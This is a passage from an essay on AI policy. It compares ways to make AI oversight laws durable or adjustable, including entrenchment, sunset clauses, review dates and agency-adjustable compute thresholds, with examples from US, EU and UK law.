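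Rules about new technology also become outdated. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 gave emails weaker protection once a company had stored them for more than 180 days, a rule that made sense when storage was expensive and people downloaded their mail. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to change it, but the Senate did not pass the bill. Compute thresholds for AI could become outdated much faster as training methods improve.

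Rules that are easy to repeal are usually also easy to make, so a future president could require stricter testing as quickly as Biden required the compute survey. Supporters of oversight would lose that option if every change needed an act of Congress.

### The case for stability

Supporters of stability can reply that governments often close agencies for reasons unrelated to their performance. James and colleagues found that poor performance did not increase the risk of closure and that replacements did no better. If this is also true of AI bodies, easy repeal would cause disruption without correcting many mistakes. The Institute for Government's *All Change* similarly argues that British governments tend to abolish and recreate organizations as a substitute for progress. It also blames poor institutional memory, since officials unaware of earlier attempts are likely to repeat them.

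Stability is especially valuable for reporting duties because several years of reports can show that a threshold is wrong. If a government repeals the duty in its first year, nobody will have the information to judge whether the repeal was a mistake.

This reply is weaker for rules that restrict what developers can do, because a mistaken ban could keep useful models off the market for years, while a mistaken reporting duty wastes some staff time. It is therefore reasonable to make a duty to measure and publish harder to repeal than a limit on development.

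### Can a legislature bind its successors?

Entrenchment means making a law harder to repeal than it was to pass. An ordinary statute normally cannot entrench itself. In Britain, one Parliament cannot bind the next, and American lawyers generally hold that a Congress cannot stop a later one from repealing its laws by simple majority.

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, challenged the rule that a legislature cannot bind its successors. They argued that legislatures already do this in practice, for example by borrowing money that later taxpayers must repay, so entrenched statutes should be allowed too. McGinnis and Rappaport (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, replied that a bare majority should not be able to demand a larger majority for repeal. They argued that a law that needs a two-thirds vote to repeal should need a two-thirds vote to pass.

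No AI law passed so far contains an entrenchment provision of this kind. Their protection comes from the ordinary difficulty of passing a repeal and from the people who would oppose one. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, point out that such practical obstacles can protect a policy as effectively as a formal rule. An AI reporting law might be protected in this way if insurers, researchers and hospitals came to rely on the reports.

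### Sunset clauses, review dates and adjustable thresholds

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which gives lawmakers an alternative to permanent rules and rules that one person can revoke. Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that this suits new problems, because lawmakers can act while they know little and revisit the decision once they know more.

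The drawback of a sunset clause is that a law's supporters need the votes to keep it, whereas without one its opponents need the votes to repeal it. A permanent AI reporting law would survive if the president came to oppose it but both chambers supported it, because opponents could not pass a repeal. If the same law had a sunset clause, the president could end it by vetoing the renewal, unless two-thirds of both chambers voted to override the veto. The end dates in the bills to codify the US center would work this way.

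Renewals also give companies repeated chances to weaken a law. In *The Sun Also Rises*, a study of temporary tax provisions, Kysar (2006) warned that each expiry date encourages lobbying and lets politicians seek contributions from those affected. Large AI developers can afford to lobby at every renewal, while the public may lose interest after the first.

Congress can also miss the expiry date, as it did when the Defense Production Act lapsed in 2025. It could reduce this risk by setting the date well away from elections and spending deadlines, and by requiring an independent evaluation a year before it. It could also let existing duties continue for a fixed period while it debates the renewal.

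A review date is safer for a reporting duty than an expiry date because the law continues if the legislature does nothing. The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to evaluate the Act and report by 2 August 2029, then every four years. California requires yearly advice on whether to update its definitions. But reviews are easier to ignore than expiry dates, and AI can change a lot in four years.

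A law can make some provisions permanent and others easy to end. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 gave most of its temporary powers a two-year limit and required the House of Commons to vote every six months on whether they should continue. An AI law could set similar limits and votes for emergency powers to block models, while making the duty to report incidents permanent.

Lawmakers can also set a duty in statute but let an agency change the technical threshold. The EU AI Act lets the Commission amend its 10^25 FLOP threshold as technology changes, but the European Parliament or the Council can object before the amendment takes effect. This process is faster than passing a new law and still lets elected politicians stop a bad change.

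The same flexibility would let a hostile agency raise the threshold until the duty covered almost nobody, and the FRONTIER Act would allow only increases. A statute could instead set limits in both directions. For example, it could start at 10^26 operations and let the agency choose any figure between 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, with published reasons for each change. A hostile agency could then at most double the threshold without a new law.
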